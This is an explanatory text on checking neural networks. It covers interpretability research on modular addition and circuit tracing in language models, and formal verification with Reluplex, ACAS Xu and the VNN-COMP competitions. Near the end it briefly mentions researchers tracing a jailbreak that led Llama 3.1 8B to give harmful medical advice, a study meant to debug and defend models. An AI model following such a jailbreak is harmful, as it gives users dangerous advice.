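Covering a neuron with one input also gives a tester little information about other inputs that activate it. Aghababaeyan and colleagues note that code coverage relies on the assumption that inputs exercising the same part of a program tend to fail or succeed together. That assumption isn't always true of code, as the muted aircraft at 80 and 300 metres showed, but a reader could inspect that code path and see which distances it allowed. Adversarial examples break the assumption in networks, because two nearly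 identical images can get different answers. To work out which other inputs a successful test gives evidence about, a tester would need to know what the neurons compute.

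## Can the learned algorithm be recovered and read?

Engineers face a similar problem with ordinary software when they have a program's machine instructions but not the source code, which contains the comments and variable names. They can still reverse engineer the program by working out what each part of its memory stands for and what the instructions do with it.

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Chris Olah, 2022) compares a neural network to a compiled program. The weights correspond to the instructions, the activations to the contents of memory, and the arrangement of layers to the processor that runs the program. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover a network's algorithm.

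Olah argues that the central task is to find the network's variables. The line "y = x + 5" means little to a reader who doesn't know what x and y are. A reverse engineer has to divide a program's memory into variables and work out what each one represents, and someone reading a network has to do the same with its activations. The variables may be single neurons or, if superposition is common, combinations of neurons. Olah argues that the effort could be worthwhile because the weights, like code, are a finite description of what the network does on every possible input, and nobody can test all of those inputs.

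Unlike a compiled program, which people first wrote in readable form, a network never had a readable version, and training may have produced something that has no short description.

### One network decoded in full

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, recovered the whole algorithm a small network had learned. They trained the network on addition modulo 113, which means taking two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and returning the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7.

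The network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, but with only one layer and 512 neurons. It saw 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs in training and eventually got nearly all the others right too. Nanda and colleagues found that it adds numbers by rotating around a circle:

1. It converts each number n into the angle 2πkn/113 and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. The whole number k determines how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go around the circle.
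2. It multiplies these sines and cosines to get the sine and cosine of the two angles' sum. This uses the identity cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y and its counterpart for the sine.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes the cosine of the difference between the summed angle and the angle for c. If c is correct, the two angles point in the same direction and the cosine is 1, the highest possible value.
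4. It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the results, and returns the c with the highest total.

A single circle wouldn't separate the answers well. With k = 1, neighbouring numbers are about 3 degrees apart, so for 100 + 20 the wrong answer 8 would score 0.998, barely less than the correct answer 7, which would score 1. If the network's five values of k count equally, 7 scores 5 and 8 scores about −2.

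Nanda and colleagues supported this reading by showing that ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five key frequencies, describe almost all of the mapping from the neurons to the outputs. When they removed those frequencies, the network did no better than chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. Replacing the network's outputs with a weighted sum of the predicted cosines further reduced its already tiny test error.

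A reader can compare these steps with the definition of modular addition and see why they give the right answer. Verifying this network didn't require this comparison, though, because a computer can try all 12,769 pairs almost instantly. The researchers also had an exact definition of the task and familiar mathematics for describing the solution, neither of which is available for recognising cats.

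### The same task, a different algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some had learned a different algorithm, which they call the Pizza. They call the first algorithm the Clock. Both algorithms place the numbers on a circle. The Clock adds the two numbers' angles, while the Pizza finds the point halfway between the numbers and determines the answer from the slice of the circle that contains it.

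The Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle. On a clock face, for example, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so the midpoint of both pairs is the centre. But the sums are 8 and 10, so the centre can't indicate the right answer. The network compensates by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently. In one network, a single circle gave the right answer for 32.8 percent of pairs, and three circles together gave it for 91.4 percent.

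This weakness also helped the researchers tell the two algorithms apart. In a Pizza network, but not a Clock network, the score for the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are. When Zhong and colleagues isolated the circles in a network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in its outputs and the Clock formula for about 75 percent. Networks switched sharply from one algorithm to the other as the researchers varied their width and the strength of their attention. Some ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm at once, and others did something more complicated.

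An engineer therefore can't decode one network and assume that the next works the same way, even if it has a similar design and the same training data. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a more abstract algorithm that such networks share. If one exists, it would reduce this problem for modular addition, but other tasks would need their own analysis.

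A network can also seem unreadable because the reader is using the wrong mathematics. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found a simple algorithm in networks that multiply modulo a prime number. These networks had appeared to use every frequency, which suggested that their algorithm was less interpretable. The algorithm turns multiplication into addition by treating each number as a power. Modulo 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 equal to 3² and 4 equal to 3⁴. To multiply 2 by 4, one can add the exponents and get 3⁶, which is 1 modulo 7. When the numbers are rearranged in order of their exponents, it becomes visible that the network uses only a few frequencies.

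### Circuit tracing, step by step

Researchers have no such formula to look for in a language model that can write about almost anything. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed a more general method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others, and how strongly, as the model generated one token.

Language models contain two main kinds of layer. Neuron layers process the information at each token separately, and attention layers move information from one token to another. The method treats them differently:

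1. **Replace the neuron layers.** The researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the outputs of all the neuron layers. Its units are the features. Each one reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training penalises both inaccurate imitation and having many features active at once. The largest version for the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.
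2. **Fix attention.** The researchers run the original model on one prompt and record how strongly each token draws on the others. They then treat these values as constants, along with the factors that the model uses to scale its activations.
3. **Add error terms.** The imitation is imperfect, so the researchers add the difference between the real and the imitated output at each layer. The result now matches the original model exactly on this prompt.
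4. **Compute the edges.** An edge's strength is the activation of the earlier feature multiplied by its effective weight on the later one, which adds up all the direct routes between them. Suppose "ends in 6" has an activation of 3 and an effective weight of 0.5 on "6 + 9". This edge contributes 1.5. If "ends in 9" contributes 1.6 and an error term contributes −0.2, the total for "6 + 9" is 2.9. These numbers are made up, but the totals in a real graph add up in the same way.
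5. **Prune the graph.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A program estimates each node's influence on the output through every path and removes the weakest nodes and edges.
6. **Label and group the features.** Researchers read texts that activate each feature, look at which output tokens it promotes, and group features that have similar roles.
7. **Test the result.** They change a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

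Step 7 is essential because after step 3 the adjusted replacement has the same output as the original on this prompt, but may reach it by a different mechanism.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36+59, the attribution graph showed several parallel routes. One computes the last digit: features for a final 6 and a final 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Another estimates the rough size: features for numbers around 30 and around 59 contribute to a feature for sums around 92. A further route estimates the size somewhat more precisely. The routes combine in the last layers, where 95 fits both the size and the final digit.

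The "6 + 9" step works like an entry in an addition table, and the model needs it because of how features add up their inputs. A feature that detected sums of 5 directly would have to fire for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The contributions of those four digits, paired differently, also make up the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature would fire for at least one of these too, although neither equals 5. An intermediate feature for particular pairs of digits avoids this problem.

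Interventions mostly supported the graph. When the team reversed the features for the final 6, the last-digit route weakened while the rough-size route stayed mostly intact. The model output 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the original tens digit. By the same logic, reversing the features for the final 9 should have produced 92, but the output was 91. The team warns against overinterpreting the exact numbers.

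If this reading is right, a fault on the rough-size route could produce answers that have the correct last digit but are off by ten. A tester could look for sums where this happens. Ordinary tests might find the same errors, but the graph gives testers a reason to expect them.

The researchers also examined all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found that most connections between the relevant features made sense across them. Having the full set helped greatly. When they labelled features from sample texts alone, they made many mistakes, such as taking the "6 + 9" feature for one that detects any sum ending in 5. Nobody can run every relevant input to check the label of a feature connected with refusing harmful requests.

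### How much of the model do the graphs capture?

The replacement in step 1 is still a rough imitation. Without error terms, the largest replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues selected prompts where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80 percent confidence, so that easy predictions didn't inflate the score.

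A graph with error terms consists only partly of features that someone can try to read. One example graph had a completeness score of 0.80, meaning features accounted for about 80 percent of the inputs to its nodes, weighted by importance. Its replacement score, which measures how much of the influence on the output one can trace back to the prompt, was only 0.61.

Pruning the graph leaves out more of the behaviour. By default, it cuts the number of nodes about tenfold, and the resulting graph explains about 20 percent less. For one prompt about an acronym, completeness fell from 0.87 in a lightly pruned graph with 236 nodes to 0.70 in the default graph with 55.

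The researchers also compared how the original model and the adjusted replacement responded to the same change. One layer later, the effects had fairly similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical direction). The differences grew considerably over later layers. The graph is therefore most reliable over short distances, but a safety requirement usually concerns the whole route from input to output.

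The gaps can be largest where an explanation would be most useful. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled request for password-stealing software. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, even though an answer can depend on a feature staying off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. If the model invents a fact about someone, an investigator needs to know why the "can't answer" features were off. In ordinary code, a reader can still see the branch that the program didn't take. With an attribution graph, the investigator has to guess which of millions of inactive features mattered, or compare the prompt with a similar one that activates the relevant features.

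### Why attention went where it did

Because the method holds attention fixed, the original graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "B" when asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The graph shows that the model copied "B" from the question, but not why it chose B over A.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) filled in part of this gap a few months later. Each attention layer has many units called heads, and each head scores how strongly one token should draw on another. It computes this score by multiplying the two tokens' activations together through learned weights. If the activations are sums of features, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features, one from each token. The researchers also record which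 heads carry each edge of the graph.

In the history question, the important heads favoured tokens with a "correct answer" feature, especially when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers tested this by weakening the feature on option B and adding it to A or C. The graph now covers the choice of a letter, but they couldn't fully explain how 1945, the correct year, came to have the "correct answer" feature, because error terms hid the inputs from other tokens.

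Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how the model answers whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads responded when the colour and the object matched, and another responded when they didn't. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the input to these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads seemed to help check whether 18 + 5 is 23. The researchers found no clear evidence for another plausible explanation, that the model works out the banana's colour and compares it with "yellow".

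To track the attention heads, the researchers used a different kind of feature, which makes influence through the neuron layers add up less neatly than before. The results may therefore apply only to the particular prompt. The researchers also can't yet automatically find cases where a head didn't attend to one token because another competed for its attention.

### How do researchers know they have the right circuit?

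Interventions are the main test. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use two versions. First they keep the circuit and set everything else of the same kind to its average activation, to see whether the circuit can do the task alone. Then they do the reverse, to see whether the rest of the model can manage without it. Their score for the first test is

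faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything averaged) / (full model − everything averaged)

Suppose the full model scores "are" 5 points higher than "is" after "The parents", but only 1 point higher when everything is averaged. If the circuit alone gives a 4.6-point gap, it recovers 3.6 of the 4 points lost to averaging, so its faithfulness is 0.9. If removing the circuit leaves a 1.2-point gap, the rest of the model retains 0.2 of those 4 points, or 5 percent. For Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both tests.

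The scores are averages over sentences built from a few templates, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". A circuit may score well on these sentences and still miss a mechanism that the model uses in others.

Researchers also have to avoid choosing only the examples that work. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) guarded against this in *DifFRACT*, which applied circuit tracing to image generators. They built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later succeeded. In ten experiments, people compared images with and without an intervention, not knowing which was which. Changing features chosen from the graph corrected a model's bias towards a particular colour more often than changing the target feature alone. This is good evidence that the graphs contain useful information, although each one explains only a single feature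 at a single step of generating an image.

Planted circuits provide a more direct test. Researchers write a network's weights by hand, or translate a short program into weights, then check whether a tracing method finds the algorithm they put in. In the small network that computes |x₁ − x₂|, for example, a good method should find two neurons that measure the difference in opposite directions. Failing on such a network shows that a method is unreliable, but passing is weaker evidence that it works on trained networks, whose weights are usually much less tidy.

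For very small trained networks, a computer can check every candidate explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 interpretations across all the circuits.

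Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for computing XOR. One checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. The other checks for each of the two combinations in which only one input is true. For each algorithm, they searched for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as its intermediate steps would, and they found perfect matches for both.

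As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic functions reduced the number, but only up to four functions. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one interpretation.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their toy networks are very different from language models, where the problem may be less severe. They also describe a pragmatic reply, that an explanation of a network might be good enough if people can use it to predict what the network will do and how to change it. The analogy is to classical mechanics, which has several formulations that posit different things but make the same predictions, so people use whichever is convenient.

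This reply is reasonable for someone who wants to change a model's behaviour. But in verification, two explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree about an untested one, and that input may be dangerous. *The Clock and the Pizza* suggests working out where the two algorithms make different predictions and measuring the networks there. This requires someone to have thought of both explanations.

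These uncertainties make an attribution graph quite different from a trace of ordinary code.

| | Trace of the alert function | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | every step of one run | the strongest influences on one output |
| Names | the programmer chose them | researchers inferred them from examples |
| Gaps | none | error terms, pruned nodes, inactive features |
| Other inputs | the path condition shows which ones behave alike | researchers have to trace or test them |

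### Tracing the neurons themselves

Error terms arise because the replacement imitates the neuron layers imperfectly. Tracing the original neurons would avoid them, but most researchers considered neurons too polysemantic for this.

Arora and colleagues found that earlier comparisons with learned features had put neurons at a disadvantage. Researchers had measured the output of each neuron layer, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Measuring each neuron's own activation instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating influence then closed the remaining gap between neurons and learned features on the grammar task.

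They also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The circuit had 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", which matched the groups Anthropic's researchers had found using learned features in a different model. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing any other group except "state" also changed the model's top answer.

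The match between two models and two methods is encouraging, but people chose the 23 neurons by their descriptions and could have favoured the expected story. Ameisen and colleagues also found in their tests that learned features were substantially more interpretable than neurons, even after setting weak activations to zero. Arora and colleagues object that this isn't the right comparison, because the tracing method should select the neurons by their influence. Neither group has settled which units best explain a model's behaviour in general.

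Even a small circuit takes a lot of work to read, so *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the grouping and labelling. It groups neurons that respond to the same words in the prompt and have similar effects on the output. One language model writes descriptions of each group, and another uses them to predict the group's behaviour. For the Dallas task, the correlation between predicted and actual effects on the output averaged 0.81 with these descriptions and 0.65 with human ones. The two kinds of description were about equally good for predicting which words activate a group. The comparison favours the machine descriptions because the system keeps the best-scoring of several candidates.

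### Training networks to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) changed the network instead of the tracing tool. They trained language models in which most weights had to be zero, so each neuron had few connections. On simple tasks, the resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar prediction error. The circuits could do the tasks on their own, and removing them severely impaired the models.

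In an ordinary model, a single weight can be part of many circuits and contribute differently to each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. Explaining weights individually comes closer to reading a program one instruction at a time.

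So far this work covers simple behaviours in models with limited abilities. For a small component such as a collision warning, an engineer might accept some loss of accuracy to get a network that people can inspect. For existing language models, Gao and colleagues propose training a sparse model alongside the ordinary one, with simple conversions called "bridges" between the two at each layer, so that a computation can pass from one to the other and still give good predictions. Researchers then need to test how well an explanation of the sparse model applies to the ordinary one, much as they do with Anthropic's replacement models.

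### Is reverse engineering the right goal?

Some researchers doubt that this approach can work for the largest models. In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott published a commentary titled *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), a paper on recovering circuits, cites their commentary.

Sceptics can draw several arguments from the results of circuit tracing. A pruned graph for one token often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues say their published accounts simplify even the limited understanding that their graphs provide. If an accurate explanation of a model has to be nearly as complicated as the model, no person will be able to use it, and a shorter one may leave out what matters. Arora and colleagues also note that methods trained directly for a purpose,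 such as detecting a concept or steering a model's behaviour, often outperform learned features. An engineer with such a purpose may therefore not need a circuit.

Olah responds to the argument from size by noting that a compiled operating system is also enormous, and people can often understand one eventually. He never expected the work to be easy or to give short answers. But proving even the small seL4 kernel correct took about 20 person-years, with the source code available. A language model has billions of weights and no source code, so the comparison suggests that understanding one would require automation.

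Defenders can also point to uses that don't require understanding the whole model. Arora and colleagues used ADAG to trace a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards) that made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct give harmful medical advice. They found groups of neurons responsible for the jailbreak and could change the model's behaviour by adjusting them. This resembles debugging, where an engineer starts with a known failure and looks for its cause.

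Verification also has to establish that no other path leads to the same failure. A programmer who finds the line that silences the collision alert can search the code for other lines that do the same, but someone who finds neurons behind one jailbreak has no comparable way to search for the model's other paths to harmful advice.

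## Can a network's behaviour be proved?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification for every input in a stated set. For small networks, it can rule out every route to a failure at once, without anyone having to know what the neurons represent.

The small collision network allows such a proof by hand. Suppose the alert must be on for every aircraft that is within 100 metres and isn't flying away. In the network's units, this means x₁ is between 0 and 1 and x₂ is zero or more.

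1. The first neuron's total, −0.9·x₁ + 0.4·x₂ + 2.1, is lowest when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. It is then 1.2, so the first activation h₁ is never below 1.2.
2. The second neuron's total, 0.7·x₁ − 1.2·x₂ + 0.3, is highest at the same point, where it equals 1.0. The second activation h₂ is never above 1.0.
3. The output, 1.5·h₁ − 0.8·h₂ − 0.6, is therefore at least 1.8 − 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.4.

An output above zero turns the alert on, so the network meets this requirement for all of these aircraft.

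### Bounding and splitting

The proof works by bounding, which carries ranges of values through the network as abstract interpretation does through ordinary code. It has the same weakness, which shows up in the two-neuron network that measures the distance between its inputs:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the requirement is that the output never exceeds 1. Each neuron's total lies between −1 and 1, so each activation lies between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most 2. This bound is correct, but it is too loose to prove the requirement because it allows for both neurons reaching 1 at once, when in fact they are never on together.

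Splitting the problem by activation pattern removes the slack:

- If only the first neuron is on, the output is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1 − 0 = 1.
- If only the second is on, the output is x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1.
- If both are off, the output is 0.
- Both can't be on, so this case needs no bound.

The output therefore never exceeds 1. Case splitting works like symbolic execution, with activation patterns in place of paths, and the number of cases can double with every neuron. Practical tools combine the two techniques. They compute bounds first, because a neuron whose total is always positive, like the first one in the collision proof, needs no split. They then split on one of the remaining neurons and recompute the bounds. The new bounds are tighter and may show that other neurons need no split either. For a network with few inputs, a tool can also divide the set of inputs into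 smaller boxes and compute bounds for each one separately.

In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues distinguish complete methods from incomplete ones. Given enough time, a complete method either proves the property or finds a counterexample. An incomplete method, such as bounding alone, can handle larger networks but sometimes can't determine whether the property holds. In the example above, bounding alone would have to return "unknown".

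### The aircraft networks

The best-known early proofs concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored the right advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to "strong left" and "strong right", and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

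Engineers had checked an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wanted to cover the situations in between as well. Their tool searches for a counterexample in the following way:

1. It writes the network and the negated requirement as a list of linear equations and limits. Each ReLU neuron gets two variables, one for its total and one for its activation.
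2. It uses the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear problems, to find values within all the limits. At this stage, a neuron's two variables may contradict each other, for instance with a total of 0 and an activation of 0.5.
3. It repairs such contradictions one at a time, which can push other values outside their limits, so it repairs those too.
4. If the same neuron needs repair five times, the tool splits the problem into one case with the neuron on and one with it off.
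5. If all the values eventually fit together, they describe a counterexample. If every case ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the requirement holds.

Katz and colleagues tested ten requirements. Five of them show the range of results.

| Requirement | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved for all | 7.8 hours |
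| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 4.6 days for the 41 |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | none |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | counterexample | 11.1 hours |

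The counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the original table that simulations had also turned up, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Reluplex cut the 2³⁰⁰ conceivable activation patterns to about a million cases, and some requirements needed far fewer. For the requirement about an intruder straight ahead, Katz and colleagues report 52,080 splits across all 42 networks, an average of 1,240 per network. After Reluplex had split on about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds often determined whether each of the others was active.

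These proofs cover exactly the inputs that the researchers specified. "Straight ahead" meant within about 3.4 degrees of the aircraft's heading and 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, with both aircraft flying fast. The proof does not cover what the networks advise at 1,400 feet. It also covers only the advice, and Katz and colleagues left for later work the question of whether following that advice avoids a collision.

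They also checked whether small changes to an input change the advice. In one of five test situations, they proved that changes of up to 0.025 in each input don't alter the advice, but found a change of no more than 0.05 that does. In another, the proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1. The time a proof takes therefore depends heavily on the size of the input set as well as on the network.

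The researchers didn't claim that Reluplex would work on everything. Stanford Engineering reports that it couldn't handle networks with millions of neurons and that nobody had independently verified the tool itself.

### How far the tools have come

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verification tools in an annual competition. Each problem consists of a network, a requirement and a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the main track of the latest competition had 13 tools and 3,373 problems. The problems were grouped into 24 sets, up from the 16 that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

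The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems, or 94 percent. It proved the requirement in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Problems on the ACAS Xu networks once took hours or days, but three tools solved all 186 of them within the limit of 116 seconds each. These included the strong-turn requirement, on which Reluplex ran out of time. Faster hardware accounts for some of this progress, but the methods have improved too.

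The leading tools use better bounds than plain intervals. They enclose each neuron between straight lines, and so keep track of how its activation depends on the inputs. When a neuron's total t lies between −1 and 1, for example, ReLU(t) is never above (t + 1)/2. Applying this line to both neurons of the distance network gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, so the bound is exactly 1 without any case splitting. A tool can compute such linear bounds for many cases at once on a graphics processor and split only where they are too loose.

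The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding agent. The competition also included SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool meant to show how many problems need no sophisticated method. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs. Finding a mistake in a network is often much easier than proving that there is none.

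The 94 percent applies to the competition's problems and is weak evidence about networks in general. Participants vote on which sets of problems to include, and those who propose the sets choose networks that the tools have some chance of handling. The winner solved 63.3 percent of 60 problems that one organiser selected partly for their difficulty. In these problems, the tools must determine whether an image classifier, small by current standards, gives an image the same label when every pixel changes slightly.

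The image classifiers had also been trained with a method designed to make such proofs easier, which tends to reduce accuracy. One of them labels 83.5 percent of test images correctly, and for 66.0 percent the winning tool can prove that the label stays correct under any change of up to 2 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, the figures are 57.2 and 35.5 percent. An engineer who wants a guarantee may therefore have to accept more mistakes on ordinary images.

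### What is possible for language models

The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters (its weights and other learned numbers), about as many as the smallest version of GPT-2. It recognises images, and the 18 problems about it involve changing anywhere from one pixel to all of them. Dolcetti and colleagues point out that language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters.

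Attention, like size, is an obstacle to verification, because it multiplies activations together and these products are harder to bound than a ReLU. The competition includes two image transformers, but they have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and they label about 60 percent of test images correctly. Their designers shrank them and replaced one of their standard components to make verification feasible.

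Another set of problems deals with sentences, such as a user asking a chatbot whether it is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a separate network with about 4,000 parameters sorts the lists into two classes. To set a problem, the designers reword a sentence in several ways, compute each version's numbers, and draw the smallest box that contains them all. The tool then tries to prove that the small network puts every point in the box in the right class. Such a proof covers only the small network, and it doesn't apply to any other rewording that the language model places outside the box.

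*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further and checks the next word that the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 predicts when the numbers representing the words of a prompt change slightly. Changes this small rarely turn one word into another, so the result barely applies to different prompts. It also isn't a strict proof, because the method multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor chosen through experiments. With a factor of 1.5, some of the certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, the researchers found no wrong ones in 450 checks, but one of their main success rates fell from 54 to 40 percent.

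Nobody can prove anything close to "this model never gives instructions for making a weapon" for today's large language models. Engineers can still prove properties of a small network that filters the model's inputs, or of ordinary code around the model.

### Trying every input

Some networks have so few possible inputs that a computer can simply try them all. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, do this for simplified versions of the aircraft networks, called HCAS for horizontal manoeuvres and VCAS for vertical ones. The table of right answers lists each input at fixed steps, so it has a finite number of entries. Their method is as follows:

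1. They train a network to reproduce the table.
2. They run the network on every entry and compare its advice with the table's.
3. They store the entries that the network gets wrong in a second, much smaller table, the "safety net".
4. In flight, the system looks in the small table first and uses the network only if the situation isn't there.

In the best designs, the network reproduces at least 97 percent of the entries and the small table supplies the rest, so the combined system is right on every entry. It is almost a thousand times smaller than the original horizontal table and over ten times smaller than the vertical one. Even a poor network would be safe with such a table, but it would need a bigger one.

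But a real aircraft will usually be somewhere between two entries. The guarantee applies only to the listed points, so either the system has to round each measurement to one of them or engineers need a separate argument about the gaps. An earlier version of Safety Nets covered the gaps by dividing the space into 304,000 boxes and using verification tools, including Reluplex, to check the network's advice throughout each box. This gives a stronger guarantee, but the researchers applied it only at fixed speeds and with no time left before the aircraft reached the same height.

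The approach suits a network with a handful of inputs and a complete table of right answers, where the network is used mainly to save memory. It can't work for text, which has too many possible inputs and no table of the right response to each. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, for example, allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens.

### Complexity and rounding

Better tools will not remove every obstacle. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which places it among a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then the statement "a or b or c" has the value

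1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

This gives 0 if all three are 0, and 1 otherwise. Many such pieces can be joined into a network that reaches a certain output only if the whole puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists doubt is possible. The result concerns the worst case, so a tool could still be fast on many networks that people use.

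Many proofs also treat the network's numbers as exact, but a computer rounds them to a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore produce different outputs from the same network. If a proof leaves only a tiny margin, the deployed network may violate a requirement that it would meet with exact arithmetic.

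This problem affected the competition too, because its organisers used to accept counterexamples that missed the requirement's limits by a small tolerance. One tool could therefore prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required the input to meet the stated limits exactly and computed every output with the same software. They acknowledge that very close cases can still depend on the details of the calculation. Some tools account for rounding, including PyRAT, which came third. Its developers describe it as sound for arithmetic with rounding on ordinary processors.

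The verifiers can also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or came without a valid counterexample. To catch such errors, two of the problem sets contain planted counterexamples or puzzles with known answers. A proof checker confirmed every logical step of the seL4 kernel's proof, but the competition doesn't yet require proofs that another program could check. The organisers name this as a long-term goal.

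### Writing down what the network should do

The most serious limit is that a proof needs a specification, which most learned tasks lack, and even a perfect verifier would not remove it. Distance is an input to the ACAS Xu networks, so an engineer can write a requirement about it. But a camera image is thousands of brightness values, and nobody has a formula for which combinations show a pedestrian.

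The usual substitute is robustness. An engineer takes a photograph that a person has labelled "pedestrian" and proves that the network gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of it. This rules out some adversarial examples. The network could still miss a pedestrian in a different coat, because a photograph of that pedestrian would be far from the original when measured pixel by pixel. A network that labels every image "pedestrian" would also be robust in this sense.

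Another substitute is to use a second network to define the set of images. In one of the competition's problem sets, a generator network produces pictures of a vehicle ahead from the distance to the vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. The tool joins the generator to the network that estimates the distance and tries to prove that the estimate is close to the distance the generator was given. The set of inputs now has only five dimensions and a clear meaning. But the generator is itself a learned network with no specification, and the proof covers only pictures it can produce, which may not include any with fog, for example.

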